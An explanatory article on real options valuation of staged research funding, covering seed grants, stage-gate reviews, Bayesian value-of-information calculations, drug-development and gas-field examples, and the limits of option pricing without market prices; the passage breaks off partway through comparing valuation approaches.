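# Real options valuation of research projects and staged funding commitments

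## What is a real option, and when does a research grant contain one?

A real option is the right, without the obligation, to make a later decision about a project after learning more. It is called "real" because the decision concerns something like a factory, an oil field, a drug or a line of research, rather than shares or other securities. A company that leases land with oil under it holds a real option, because it can watch the oil price before it decides whether to drill. A funder that pays for a small pilot study also holds one if it can decide later whether to pay for a large study. Real options valuation is the attempt to calculate the value of such rights. It grew out of the pricing of financial options in the 1970s and is usually applied to projects that cost money in steps and stay uncertain for years, such as oil exploration and drug development.

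The older method, net present value (NPV), adds up the benefits a project should bring, discounts them for delay, and subtracts the costs. Trigeorgis objects in *Real Options* that this treats managers as passive, as if they chose a plan on the first day and carried it out whatever happened. He keeps NPV and adds to it the value of the options that active management makes possible. This added value can matter a good deal for a seed grant, a small, short grant made partly to learn whether a larger one is worthwhile. The seed grant's own results may not justify its cost, but the funder may still do well to make it because of what it can reveal about the follow-on programme, the larger commitment that may come afterwards.

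### From a share option to a seed grant

A call option on a share gives its holder the right to buy the share at a fixed price, the exercise price, on or before an expiry date. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) guide *Intellectual Property Valuation in Biotechnology and Pharmaceuticals* gives the example of an investor who pays $5 for the right to buy a $50 share at $60. If the price rises to $70, the investor buys at $60 and gains $10, or $5 after the cost of the option. (The guide mistakenly gives the profit as $15.) If the price stays below $60, the investor lets the option lapse and loses only the $5, however far the share has fallen.

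*Investment Opportunities as Real Options* (Luehrman, 1998) matches the variables that determine a call option's value to the features of a business project. The table below does the same for a research funder that makes a $100,000 seed grant and may fund a $2 million follow-on programme. Both sums are invented.

| Call option on a share | Seed grant and follow-on programme | Where the mapping is loose |
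|---|---|---|
| Price of the option | The seed grant, $100,000 | The seed grant also produces results of its own |
| Exercise price | The cost of the follow-on programme, $2 million | The cost may change, and the funder may pay it in stages |
| Share price | The present worth of what the follow-on programme would achieve | Nobody trades research results, so there is no price to look up |
| Expiry date | The last date on which the programme could usefully start | No contract fixes it: the team may disperse, or another group may get there first |
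| Variability of the share price | The spread of values the programme might turn out to have | There is no price history from which to estimate it |
| Interest rate | What the $2 million earns while the funder waits | A foundation may care more about what other grants would achieve |

On the expiry date, option value and NPV agree. The investor buys if the asset's value, S, is greater than the exercise price, X, and gains S − X; otherwise the option is worth nothing. A manager who follows the NPV rule makes the same choice for the same gain. Luehrman explains that the two methods differ only while the decision can still wait. Waiting earns interest on the unspent money and leaves time for S to change. The investor can still benefit from a rise in S, and can avoid the consequences of a fall by not buying.

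That asymmetry is why a wide spread of outcomes raises the value of an option, and why the idea appeals to people who fund risky research. The idea is also easy to abuse, because a funder can mistake its own ignorance of a field for evidence that the field contains a great success. WIPO warns companies against entering a large figure for variability merely because a type of project is unfamiliar to them.

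Some of the gaps in the table reflect differences between real and financial options, not just missing data. The standard pricing formulas assume that a trader could copy the option's payoff with a portfolio of other assets, but Çetinkaya and Thiele (2014) point out in *Real Options*, a survey of the field, that the asset under a real option is rarely traded. The formulas also assume that buying the option does not change the asset. This is true of shares, but a seed grant trains people, builds equipment and may itself make the follow-on programme more likely to succeed. Finally, a share option belongs to one holder, whereas several firms or funders may hold the same research opportunity at once. A company loses if a rival takes up the opportunity first, though a charitable funder may be content for someone else to pay for the work.

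### How the idea reached research planning

Stewart Myers of MIT came to real options while trying to explain why companies borrow less than the tax deduction for interest seems to encourage. In *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, Myers (1976) divided a firm's value into the value of its existing assets and the present value of its opportunities to invest later. He argued that these opportunities are call options on real assets, with the future investment as the exercise price.

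His argument depends on who makes the decision. Suppose a firm can spend I next year to acquire an asset worth V, where V depends on conditions at that time. Without debt, it invests whenever V is greater than I. If it owes its lenders a payment P due after the decision, the shareholders put up I but keep only V − P, so they invest only when V is greater than I + P. With I at $10 million and P at $4 million (invented figures again), they turn down an asset worth $12 million. The same opportunity is therefore worth less to the firm with debt, because that firm will exercise its option badly. This also applies to research funders, who have their own reasons for continuing projects they should stop.

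The published version, *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977), uses the term "real options" in its abstract, and Borison, in *Real Options Analysis*, credits Myers with coining it. Borison writes that interest stayed moderate and mostly academic until the mid-1990s, when industry adopted the idea, starting with oil and gas. Research and development (R&D) was an obvious application. *Real Options*, a review of the work on business strategy by Li, James and colleagues (2007), gives the usual interpretation, in which early R&D spending is the price of the option and the cost of bringing a product to market is the exercise price.

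Merck, the American drug company, used real options analysis in the early 1990s to justify an investment in an R&D project, earlier than most of industry adopted the approach. Bowman and Moskowitz (2001) examined the case in *Real Options Analysis and Strategic Decision Making*, largely for the difficulties it exposed. They found that the assumptions in standard option models can conflict with the conclusions of a strategic analysis of the same project, so users need to understand the mathematics and may often have to build a model for each case. Merck's experience is good evidence that a large research company could use the method for an actual decision, but a single case can hardly show whether the method improved that decision.

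### The options to abandon, expand, contract, defer and switch

The option to abandon is the right to stop a project. Trigeorgis describes two forms of it. An airline that gives up a route can sell the aircraft, so it can choose the greater of the value of carrying on and the resale value. A builder who stops halfway saves the instalments not yet paid. Research is nearly always like the second case, since a failed study leaves little to sell. A drug company that ends development after a disappointing mid-stage trial recovers none of its money, but it avoids paying for the much larger trial that would have come next. Companies seem to have this option less often than textbooks suggest. In a 1997 survey of finance officers by Busby and Pitts, which Çetinkaya and Thiele reproduce, 49% said the option to abandon was present in no more than a fifth of their investment projects.

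The option to expand is the right to enlarge a project that has gone well. A funder uses it when one researcher's pilot year leads to a grant for a team of six. Trigeorgis calls it a "growth option" when the first project is a precondition for later ones. His example is a refinery built around a new process, which may lose money and still be worth building if it could be the first of many. Most arguments for seed grants likewise justify the first grant by the later projects it could make possible.

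Contraction, the reverse, is the right to reduce a project's scale and save part of the planned spending. A funder paying five laboratories to repeat an experiment might keep only two once the early measurements agree.

The option to defer is the right to postpone the start of a project. A funder could delay a large genetic study for two years because it expects sequencing to become cheaper. An oil company can learn how the oil price changes just by waiting, but a funder that only waits may learn nothing about whether a research idea works, because that uncertainty may not shrink until somebody does some of the research.

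The option to switch is the right to change what goes into a project or what comes out of it. WIPO describes a company whose kidney cancer drug works by reducing blood flow to tumours, and whose staff realise that it might also treat lung cancer. The company runs trials for both cancers, so strictly speaking this is an expansion. It would be a switch if the company could afford only one set of trials and moved from kidney cancer to lung cancer.

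Most projects contain several of these options, and their combined value is not simply the sum of their separate values. Li and colleagues note that the right to shut a project down temporarily makes the right to delay it less valuable, because both protect against the same bad outcome. They also note that deferral and growth can conflict, because a firm that waits for more information may lose the opportunities that an early start would have opened.

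### Stages and gates

Many organisations give these decisions fixed dates. The best-known scheme is stage-gate, a process for developing new products that the management scholar Robert Cooper devised and named. The term first appeared in print in 1988. Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* divides a major project into a discovery phase and then five stages, which run from a rough concept to the product's launch. Each stage follows a gate, a scheduled decision to continue, change or stop the project. The team brings results that it and the managers have specified beforehand. The managers judge them against set criteria and choose one of four outcomes: go, kill, hold, or recycle, which sends the work back for another attempt. Research funders usually use the term "milestones" for results agreed in advance as evidence for the decision at a gate.

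Cooper, who has a commercial interest in the scheme's name, reports one study in which 88% of American firms that develop new products used the scheme, and a later survey in which about 54% of firms worldwide used it or something similar.

A schedule of gates is not in itself a real options method, because it creates occasions for a decision without valuing the right to decide, although Cooper (2013), in *Where Are All the Breakthrough New Products?*, compares a gated project to the purchase of a series of options. His example shows how much the value can depend on the method. A project in four phases would pay $50 million if it succeeded, would cost $7 million in all, and has a 14.7% chance of getting through every phase. Multiplying the payoff by the chance of success and subtracting the full cost gives a value of $350,000, which looks like a reason to drop the project. Cooper then uses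 a decision tree, which counts the cost of a phase only if the project gets that far, and gets $5.2 million. The expected payoff is about $7.35 million in both calculations. The first assumes that the company always spends $7 million, while the second implies an average outlay of a little over $2 million, because the project would probably fail and stop early.

A company can therefore have gates and still value its projects as though it had none. The manufacturer ITT Industries came close to doing this. Its managers demanded full NPV calculations at the first gates, when teams' data were largely guesswork, and the more innovative projects suffered. According to Cooper, ITT addressed this by using gentler, qualitative criteria at the early gates, where little money was at risk.

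### Four conditions, and three grants to test them on

Option value depends on four conditions, and a grant that fails any one of them has none.

For a research grant to contain a real option, the funder must be uncertain whether the follow-on programme is worth its cost, and must learn something relevant before it next has to decide. Some of the cost must still be avoidable, since stopping saves only money that has not been spent or irrevocably promised. The funder must also be free and willing to act on what it learns. Finally, the seed grant's signal, meaning what it reveals about whether a direction is promising, must be able to change the decision. A funder that would pay for the follow-on programme after any result, or refuse after any result, gains nothing from the right to refuse, even if it learns a great deal.

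The first example is a renewable pilot study, in which a funder grants $100,000 for one year and may then commit $2 million over four more. (These sums are also invented.) Such a grant can meet every condition, giving the funder an option to expand. But calling a grant "renewable" does not guarantee this. If a year is too short for the work to produce informative results, or if the funder renews nearly everyone, the option exists formally but is worth close to nothing.

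A five-year grant of $2.1 million with no review gives the funder no option during those five years. The uncertainty is just as great, and the funder may learn just as much from annual reports, but it has promised the money and can neither stop the project nor shrink it. The researchers, however, have an option to switch if the grant lets them change direction when an idea fails. They may use that option better than a funder would because they see the evidence first, which is a serious argument for long grants without review.

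The third case is a pilot with no possible follow-on funder. Suppose the pilot succeeds completely, but the next step costs $2 million and nobody has both the money and the interest. The pilot is then worth only what its own results are worth, with no added option value. This is easy to overlook when a proposal describes the larger programme in detail but doesn't name anyone who might pay for it. If the results are published, however, a funder may appear years later, or a negative result may save another group from a costly mistake. A charitable funder can reasonably count such benefits, provided it discounts them for the chance that nobody ever acts on the results.

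Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue intended aims, makes all four conditions harder to meet. Its directions differ greatly in maturity because they differ in what can be tested today. Some concern the behaviour of existing models, so a small team can run an experiment and have an answer within weeks. Others concern systems more capable than any that exist, or seek exact mathematical definitions for notions such as "goal" and "agent", and a year of good work on them may yield nothing that an outsider could recognise as success or failure. Some are speculative, meaning that most informed people expect them to fail but they would matter greatly if they worked. The field also has an unusual deadline, because an alignment method that is ready only after the systems it was meant for may come too late to help. The arrival date of AI systems with a given level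 of capability can only be forecast, and these forecasts are called AI timelines. In the terms of the share option, the expiry date is uncertain and may fall before a follow-on programme could finish.

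## How is the value of a staged research project calculated?

The standard method is backward induction. The funder begins with the last decision it will face, finds the best choice for each thing it might have learned by then, and uses the values of those choices to evaluate the decision before it. It repeats this step until it reaches today's decision.

An example with two decisions and fictitious figures shows the method. A funder estimates that a research direction has a 10% chance of being promising. The follow-on programme would cost $5 million, and would be worth $30 million if the direction is promising and nothing if it isn't. The $30 million is the funder's own judgement, since the result has no market price. Committing to the programme at once has an expected net value of 0.1 × $30 million − $5 million, or −$2 million, so a funder who must either commit now or decline should decline.

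But this funder can first make a seed grant of $0.2 million. The grant produces a good signal with probability 0.8 if the direction is promising and 0.2 if it isn't. The second probability is above zero because small studies sometimes have lucky results. The example leaves out discounting and deadlines, both of which would lower the value of taking time to learn.

### The second decision, then the first

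Before the second decision, the funder sees either a good signal or a bad one, and can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the direction is to be promising in each case. Out of 1,000 directions like this one, 100 are promising, and 80 of those produce a good signal. Of the 900 that are not promising, 180 also produce a good signal. So 80 of the 260 directions with a good signal, or 30.8%, are promising. Of the 740 with a bad signal, 20 are promising, or 2.7%.

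| | Good signal | Bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this signal | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74 |
| Chance that the direction is promising | 0.08 ÷ 0.26 = 30.8% | 0.02 ÷ 0.74 = 2.7% |
| Value of the follow-on programme | 0.308 × $30m − $5m = $4.23m | 0.027 × $30m − $5m = −$4.19m |
| Best choice | Fund it, for $4.23m | Stop, for nothing |

The first decision is whether to make the seed grant, which has a 0.26 probability of leading to a position worth $4.23 million and a 0.74 probability of leading to one worth nothing. The grant's net value is therefore 0.26 × $4.23 million − $0.2 million, or about $0.9 million. Because this is positive, the funder should make the seed grant, even though it should not fund the direction outright.

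Even so, most of the programmes it then funds will fail. Of every 260 good signals, 180 are false positives that cost $5 million each, and the policy is profitable only because the other 80 return $30 million each.

The gain in this example comes from the 74% of cases in which the funder stops after the seed grant. The grant does not improve the direction itself, which still has a 10% chance of being promising, averaged over both signals. If the funder paid for the programme whatever the signal, the seed grant and programme together would be worth −$2.2 million, so the right to stop is worth $3.1 million.

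### How informative does the signal have to be?

A good signal matters here only if it turns a refusal into a commitment. Let p be the chance that the direction is promising before the signal and q the chance afterwards. Let K be the cost of the programme, and V its worth if the direction is promising. The funder should commit when qV is greater than K, which is the same as requiring that

q/(1 − q) > K/(V − K).

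The left-hand side is the odds that the direction is promising. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication: the odds after the signal equal the odds before it, p/(1 − p), times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if the direction is promising than if it is not. Substituting this into the inequality gives the condition

likelihood ratio > [K/(V − K)] × [(1 − p)/p].

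The first bracket divides what the funder would lose on a failure by what it would gain on a success, here $5 million ÷ $25 million, or 0.2. The second bracket is the odds against the direction, here 9 to 1. A good signal must therefore have a likelihood ratio above 0.2 × 9, or 1.8. The good signal in the example has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4.

Suppose a weaker seed grant gives a good signal with probability 0.6 if the direction is promising and 0.4 if it isn't. A good signal then multiplies the odds that the direction is promising by 1.5, which raises the chance from 10% to 14.3%. The programme breaks even at K/V, or 16.7%, so the funder would refuse to fund it after either signal. The seed grant is therefore worth −$0.2 million, its full cost.

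A seed grant can pass this test and still not be worth its price. If a good signal appears with probability 0.8 for promising directions and 0.4 for others, the ratio is 2, so a good signal changes the decision, but the gain only just covers the $0.2 million spent on the grant. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.005, the ratio is 10, but the seed grant still loses about $0.1 million because a good signal is so rare.

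When a direction looks good from the start, a seed grant matters if a bad signal could stop the programme. For example, if p were 20%, committing immediately would be worth $1 million, while seeding first would be worth $3 million.

This calculation gives what decision theorists call the value of information, which is the expected value of the best decision with the signal minus that of the best decision without it. In the original example, the best decision without the signal is to decline, which is worth $0, so the signal is worth $1.1 million before subtracting the cost of the grant. A perfect signal would be worth $2.5 million (a 10% chance of gaining $25 million), so the information alone could not justify paying more than that for a pilot study of this direction.

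The $1.1 million here and the $3.1 million above value the same flexible plan against different alternatives. The larger figure compares it with a commitment to pay for the whole project, which no sensible funder would make because it loses money. Several of the models below also calculate option value against a full commitment, which can overstate the value of flexibility.

### What does a wider spread of outcomes do?

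If a 5% chance of $60 million replaces the 10% chance of $30 million, the average payoff is still $3 million and immediate commitment is still worth −$2 million. But with the same signal, the seed grant is worth $1.05 million instead of $0.9 million. The expected payoff from the programmes the funder pays for is $2.4 million in both cases. The funder gains because fewer directions are promising, so it sees a good signal 23% of the time instead of 26% and pays for the programme less often.

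This gain is small and depends on the signal staying just as accurate. The gain would disappear if the false-alarm rate rose from 20% to a little over 23%. That could easily happen, since a year's work may be a poorer test of a very ambitious idea than of a modest one.

The wider spread adds no value for a funder that cannot respond to it. With the 0.6 and 0.4 signal, the seed grant loses $0.2 million whether the prize is $30 million or $60 million.

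Timing matters as much as accuracy. In the example with a 10% chance of success, suppose that success would be worth either $60 million or nothing, with equal probability, instead of a certain $30 million. If the funder learns which only after paying for the programme, the seed grant is worth $0.9 million, as before. If it learns before deciding, the grant is worth $1.55 million, because it can decline to pay for the programme when success would be worth nothing. Volatility therefore adds value only when the uncertainty resolves while the funder still has a decision to make.

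### Several stages

A project with more than one gate is a compound option (an option whose payoff is another option), because paying for one stage buys the right to decide whether to fund the next.

Suppose that the $5 million programme has a gate after its first $1 million, where the funder sees a second signal as accurate as the first. After two good signals, the direction has a 64% chance of being promising, and spending the remaining $4 million is worth $15.2 million. After a good signal and then a bad one, the chance is back to 10%. The expected payoff of $3 million doesn't cover the remaining $4 million, so the funder stops. Working backwards through both gates gives the seed grant a value of $1.06 million instead of $0.9 million.

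The extra gate also lowers the accuracy the first signal needs, because a good result now has to justify only the next $1 million. Even with the weak 0.6 and 0.4 signal, a good result would lead the funder to continue, and the seed grant would be worth $0.34 million. But skipping the seed grant and starting the programme, then stopping at the gate if the result there is bad, would be worth $0.36 million. A weak pilot study adds little when the main programme has a good early gate. These figures assume that the two signals are independent, given whether the direction is promising, and a second result that repeats the first one's mistakes is worth much less.

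Drug development is the standard real example, because firms pass through the same stages each time and leave records of how often they succeed. Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations*, write the value of a drug at the start of stage k as

V(k) = d(k) × p(k) × V(k + 1) − C(k),

where p(k) is the chance of reaching the next stage, d(k) the discount for the time this takes, and C(k) the cost of the stage. The recursion needs a final value to start from, and they take it from share prices. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a small firm's drug, investors have already put the chance of approval at about 90%, so the rise in the firm's market value reflects only the last tenth of the drug's value. Scaling that rise up gives an average of $2.16 billion for an approved drug.

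The table works back from this figure with their average probabilities and discounts for small firms, leaving out costs.

| Stage | Chance of advancing | Discount for time | Value at start of stage, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review | 90.2% | 0.949 | $1,847m |
| Phase III (large trials in patients) | 50.7% | 0.868 | $813m |
| Phase II (first tests of efficacy) | 36.3% | 0.886 | $261m |
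| Phase I (safety in humans) | 61.0% | 0.921 | $147m |
| Preclinical research | 61.9% | 0.919 | $84m |

Aryal and colleagues calculate the probabilities for each drug before averaging, and get an average value of $88 million at the preclinical stage. They also find that a small firm's market value rises by about $50 million when it announces a new drug candidate, and take the $38 million difference as the expected cost of development. The 95% confidence interval for this rough estimate runs from zero to $91 million.

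The $38 million is far below the cost of taking a drug to approval, because most candidates fail before the firm has to pay for the expensive trials. Aryal and colleagues roughly estimate that the option to abandon saves about 74% of what a firm would spend if it committed to every stage. They multiply the 93% of candidates that never win approval by the 80% of costs that fall in Phases II and III. Their estimate is probably too high, because many drugs fail only after their costly trials. By the probabilities in the table, 38% of candidates reach Phase II and 14% reach Phase III, so abandonment avoids between 62% and 86% of the cost of those trials, or 50% to 69% of the total.

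A research funder could use the same recursion but would have to add the decision to continue or stop at each gate. The formula omits this decision because the drug probabilities already include firms' choices to stop. For a funder, the value at a gate is the greater of zero and the right-hand side of the formula, with probabilities that depend on the results of earlier stages.

*The Valuation of R&D Projects with an Option to Expand* (Brandão, Dyer and Fernandes, 2015) includes that kind of learning in a model of a three-stage drug project. A cost overrun in one stage raises the expected cost of the next and lowers the expected quality of the drug, and the firm may quit in the middle of a stage. The paper contrasts this with an earlier model in which the firm could quit only at the end of a stage, so what it learned during a stage could not reduce that stage's cost. The 2015 model also has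 an option to expand once the drug is on the market. Such options can be worth more than the original project. Eli Lilly estimated that extending a drug against blood clots to other heart conditions would add 2 to 2.5 times the value of the original project.

### Uncertainty that only work can resolve

The funder in the seed-grant example knew what the programme would cost, but research costs are rarely that certain. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck 1992; journal version 1993) shows that the source of the uncertainty can reverse the decision to invest. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material a project will take, and the investor can resolve it only by doing the work. Input-cost uncertainty comes from outside conditions, such as wages, prices and regulations, which change whether or not anyone invests.

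Suppose a firm spends $1 on the first phase of a project. There is an even chance that this completes the project or that a second phase, costing $4, is needed. The completed project pays $2.80. The expected cost of finishing is $3, so the ordinary NPV is −$0.20. But the firm would not spend $4 to receive $2.80, so it would stop if the second phase were needed. The project's true value is therefore 0.5 × $2.80 − $1, or $0.40, and the firm should start.

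In the second example, a project costs $3 today and pays $3.20. Next year the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Investing now gains $0.20. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, gains 0.5 × $1.20, or $0.60, on average. So the firm should wait, even though the NPV of investing now is positive.

Technical uncertainty therefore favours starting early, whereas input-cost uncertainty favours delay. In the first example, the firm could learn nothing by waiting. Pindyck says that spending on such a project has a "shadow value" beyond the progress it buys, because it also reveals the remaining cost. This is again the value of information, but the information comes from the project itself rather than a separate study. A seed grant is closer to an engineering study that a firm commissions before deciding whether to build, a case Pindyck mentions only in a footnote.

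In his model, with technical uncertainty and an interest rate of zero, the firm should start if the expected cost is below (1 + β²/2) × V, where V is the payoff and β measures the uncertainty. When the standard deviation of the cost is half the expected cost, β is about 0.63, and the firm can start with an expected cost up to 20% above the payoff. When the standard deviation equals the expected cost, β is 1 and the margin is 50%. The uncertainty therefore has to be very large to justify starting a project whose expected cost is far above its payoff.

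Fluctuations in input costs have a stronger effect than technical uncertainty, and in the opposite direction. For a project that pays 10 and can absorb at most 2 a year of investment, with interest at 5%, the highest acceptable expected cost is 8.9 if there is no uncertainty. It rises to 13.8 if technical uncertainty, β, is 1, and falls to 4.9 if there is no technical uncertainty but input costs fluctuate by 20% a year.

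American electricity companies faced both technical and input cost uncertainty in 1982, when they were deciding whether to continue building nuclear plants. Pindyck estimated that a kilowatt of capacity was worth $2,000 and had an average expected cost of $1,435. If technical uncertainty had been the only kind, building would have been worthwhile at an expected cost of up to $1,881 per kilowatt. Once he allowed for yearly fluctuations of 7% in input costs, mostly from unpredictable regulation, the limit fell to between $1,251 and $1,293, and the average plant was no longer worth continuing. Some companies canceled partly built plants.

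Pindyck expects R&D to be the exception to this pattern, because its technical uncertainty is much greater. That seems right for a question nobody has studied, but less obviously right for research whose main expense is equipment or computing, which may become cheaper whatever the funder does. Pindyck credits Roberts and Weitzman (1981) with showing that the first stages of a project can be worth funding even when the project as a whole has a negative NPV. In the same year, Weitzman and two colleagues used Roberts and Weitzman's model to argue that demonstration plants for synthetic fuels might be worth building for what they would reveal about costs.

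### Simulating many uncertainties at once

Hand calculation fails once costs, payoffs and completion dates all vary, because each new decision or chance event multiplies the branches of the decision tree. Çetinkaya and Thiele call the result a "decision bush". *Patents and R&D as Real Options* (Schwartz, 2001) uses simulation instead. Its example is a drug expected to cost $100 million to develop, on which the firm can spend at most $10 million a year. A patent protects the drug for 20 years from the start of development, so each year of delay reduces the period of protected sales by a year.

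The project faces three risks. The remaining cost follows Pindyck's model of technical uncertainty, with a standard deviation of $37.8 million. The expected cash flow starts at $20 million a year and rises or falls as the firm learns about the market. The project can also fail catastrophically, for example because of a terrible side effect or a rival's patent, with a hazard rate of 7% a year. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. At that rate, about half of projects would fail in this way within ten years.

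Schwartz simulates 100,000 possible histories of the project in quarterly steps, then works backwards through them from the date the patent expires. For each quarter, he uses a regression across the histories to estimate what the project is worth, given its expected cost and cash flow at that point. The firm abandons the project if that value is less than the next quarter's spending. This is the same backward induction as in the seed-grant example, with a regression in place of Bayes' rule.

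The project's ordinary NPV is −$7.4 million. In the simulation, it is worth $5.2 million if the firm can never abandon it. It is worth $13.4 million if the firm can abandon it, which happens in 41% of the histories, mostly in the first two years. More than half of the improvement over NPV therefore does not depend on the option to abandon. It arises because finishing early at low cost adds more value than an equal delay removes, so using average figures understates the project's value.

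The next table shows what happens when Schwartz changes the expected cost. (The middle row comes from a single run, so it differs slightly from the averages above.)

| Expected cost | Value with right to abandon | Value without it | Difference | Share abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80m | $32.8m | $30.1m | $2.8m | 19% |
| $100m | $13.3m | $5.0m | $8.3m | 41% |
| $120m | $3.3m | −$14.1m | $17.4m | 71% |

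At $120 million, the right to abandon the project adds $3.3 million, not $17.4 million, because a firm without that right would never start the project. Option value in Schwartz's sense, which gives the higher figure, makes the right seem most valuable for the worst project, so a funder that ranked proposals by it would put the poorest ones first.

### When more uncertainty makes flexibility less valuable

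Schwartz also finds that greater uncertainty about cash flow raises both the value of his project and the value of the right to abandon it. Greater uncertainty about cost raises the project's value too, but slightly lowers the value of the right to abandon, because the firm can learn about cost only by continuing. It therefore continues for longer and abandons less often.

Huchzermeier and Loch (2001), in *Project Management Under Risk*, questioned the rule that uncertainty makes flexibility more valuable. In their model, managers can correct a project that is going badly as well as abandon it, and they argued that some kinds of uncertainty reduce the value of this flexibility. Santiago and Vakili (2005), in *On the Value of Flexibility in R&D Projects*, used the same model and found that more uncertainty about development or market requirements can raise or lower the value of flexibility,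 with no general rule for which. They also found that a wider spread of possible payoffs increases the value of the whole project, the value of the flexibility, or both.

*Value of Flexibility in Managing R&D Projects Revisited* (Santiago and Vakili, 2004) gives numerical examples. In one, a product earns 300 if it performs well enough for the market and nothing if it doesn't, and the market's likely requirement is easy to meet. With almost no uncertainty about the requirement, the project is worth 235.94 and flexibility adds nothing, because there is no reason to intervene. With a standard deviation of 3, flexibility is worth 13.04, but the whole project is worth only 204.07. With a standard deviation of 4, these values fall to 12.68 and 190.14. Uncertainty lowers the project's value because a harder requirement than expected can reduce the payoff to nothing, while an easier one cannot raise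 it above 300.

Another example widens the possible payoffs from 250 or 50 to 300 or nothing. The project's value rises from −2.00 to 23.51, but the value of flexibility falls from 10.80 to 8.41. In the first version, the best plan was to quit immediately and lose only the initial outlay, so the right to quit was valuable. The second version is worth carrying out, so its managers need that right less.

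Santiago and Vakili also explain why this doesn't happen with shares. If an investor had to buy a share at the exercise price whatever happened, the present value of that contract would not depend on the share's volatility. Greater volatility therefore affects only the value of the right to refuse, which it increases. In research, a change that widens the range of outcomes may also alter the average outcome, so a funder has to recalculate the value of the project itself as well as the value of being able to stop it.

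## Can option value be computed when research has no market price?

The funder in the seed-grant example had to supply its own probabilities and estimate what a success would be worth. A trader pricing a share option needs neither, because they can use the share's market price instead. Real options appeal to people partly because they hope to value research in the same objective way. This is impossible for most research, but a funder can still do some useful calculations.

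### Pricing an option by copying it

Suppose a share costs $50 today and will be worth either $70 or $40 in a year, and a trader can borrow money without interest. An option to buy the share at $60 in a year will pay either $10 or nothing. The trader can get the same payoffs by buying a third of a share and borrowing $13.33. If the share rises, the third is worth $23.33, which leaves $10 after the trader repays the loan. If the share falls, the third is worth $13.33, and repaying the loan uses all of it.

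This combination is called a replicating portfolio. It costs $3.33, so the option must cost $3.33 too. If the option sold for $5, a trader could sell it, buy the portfolio and keep $1.67 without taking any risk.

This calculation doesn't use the chance that the share will rise, so an optimist and a pessimist must agree on the option's price. A shortcut gives the same answer. If the share had a one-in-three chance of rising, its expected value would equal today's price of $50, and the option's expected payoff would be $3.33. Economists call this one-third the risk-neutral probability. It comes from the share's price and may differ from what anyone believes the chance to be.

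The Black–Scholes formula of 1973 applies this reasoning to a share whose price moves continuously and a trader who keeps adjusting the portfolio. If S is the share price, X the exercise price, T the time to expiry, r the interest rate and σ the volatility, the option is worth

S × N(d₁) − X × e^(−rT) × N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/X) + (r + σ²/2)T] ÷ (σ√T), d₂ = d₁ − σ√T, and N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d. The first term is the value of the shares in the replicating portfolio, and the second is the loan. If nobody can trade such a portfolio, the formula still gives a number, but nothing forces the option to be worth that much.

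*Valuing Oil Properties* (Smith and McCardle, 1998) shows that market prices can't be used to value every risk in a project. The owner of an oil field can use futures contracts to hedge against a fall in the oil price, but no security pays out when a particular well produces less than expected. The well's output is a private risk, meaning a project-specific uncertainty that no traded asset tracks. Research consists largely of private risk, since no security pays out when an idea turns out to work. *Much Ado About Options?* (Smith, 1999) gives the example of an early-stage drug, whose technical risks and future market share nobody can hedge perfectly.

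Companies have tried to get around the lack of a market price by finding a similar asset that does trade. Merck estimated the volatility of its research projects from the shares of biotechnology firms. Lint (2002) points out in *Retrospective Insights from Real Options in R&D* that this assumes a project has exactly the same risks as the shares. Being in a similar industry does not guarantee that. In *Real Options Analysis*, Borison discusses a textile mill that other writers had valued using the shares of textile companies. If those companies prosper at the mill's expense, the mill's value may fall when their shares rise.

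### One gas field, five answers

Borison applies five published approaches to one decision. A firm can buy and develop a gas field in the western United States for $175 million now, pay $20 million for the right to do so at the same price in two years, or walk away. The firm does not know how much gas the field contains or what the gas will sell for. During the two years, it can study the geology, drill test wells and watch the gas price.

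The "classic" approach uses a traded equivalent. Borison picks Newfield, a gas producer with a stock-market value of $1.88 billion and proved reserves of 1,200 billion cubic feet. The field has proved reserves of 100 billion cubic feet, a twelfth of Newfield's, so he values it at a twelfth of Newfield's market value, or $157 million. With Newfield's volatility of about 25%, the Black–Scholes formula gives an option value of $19 million.

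The "subjective" approach uses the same formula but replaces market data with estimates. Reserves already in production were worth about $2.25 million per billion cubic feet, which makes the field worth $225 million. With an estimated volatility of 30%, the option is worth $71 million.

The third approach relies on the "marketed asset disclaimer", the assumption that a project's NPV is a good estimate of the price it would fetch if traded. In Borison's example, the firm's geologists expect 145 billion cubic feet of gas, and its economists expect the gas price to rise by 2% a year. At a discount rate of 13%, the field is worth $322 million if production starts now and $268 million if it starts in two years. Borison simulates the project to find its volatility, builds a tree of possible values and values the option at $113 million.

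The "revised classic" approach uses option pricing for projects in which market risk dominates and an ordinary decision tree for the rest. Borison judges that the amount of gas is the main risk here, so he builds a tree from the same forecasts and discounts it at the risk-free rate of 3%. The "integrated" approach keeps the geologists' probabilities for the amount of gas but takes the risk in the gas price from the futures and options markets.

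| Approach | Value of field now | Gain from buying it now | Value of option | Gain from buying the option | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | $157m | −$18m | $19m | −$1m | Buy neither |
| Subjective | $225m | $50m | $71m | $51m | Buy the option |
| Marketed asset disclaimer | $322m | $147m | $113m | $93m | Buy the field now |
| Decision tree (revised classic) | $474m | $299m | $300m | $280m | Buy the field now |
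| Integrated | $225m | $50m | $125m | $105m | Buy the option |

Borison states the decision tree's results after subtracting what the firm pays, so he gives $280 million for that option. The table adds the payments back to make the rows comparable.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the inputs?

Much of the disagreement in the table arises because Borison changes the data along with the approach, though he presents the table as evidence that the choice of approach matters enormously.

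The classic and subjective approaches use the same formula, so their $52 million difference must come from the inputs. Changing only the value of the field, from $157 million to $225 million, raises the option's value from $19 million to $67 million. The higher volatility adds the remaining $4 million.

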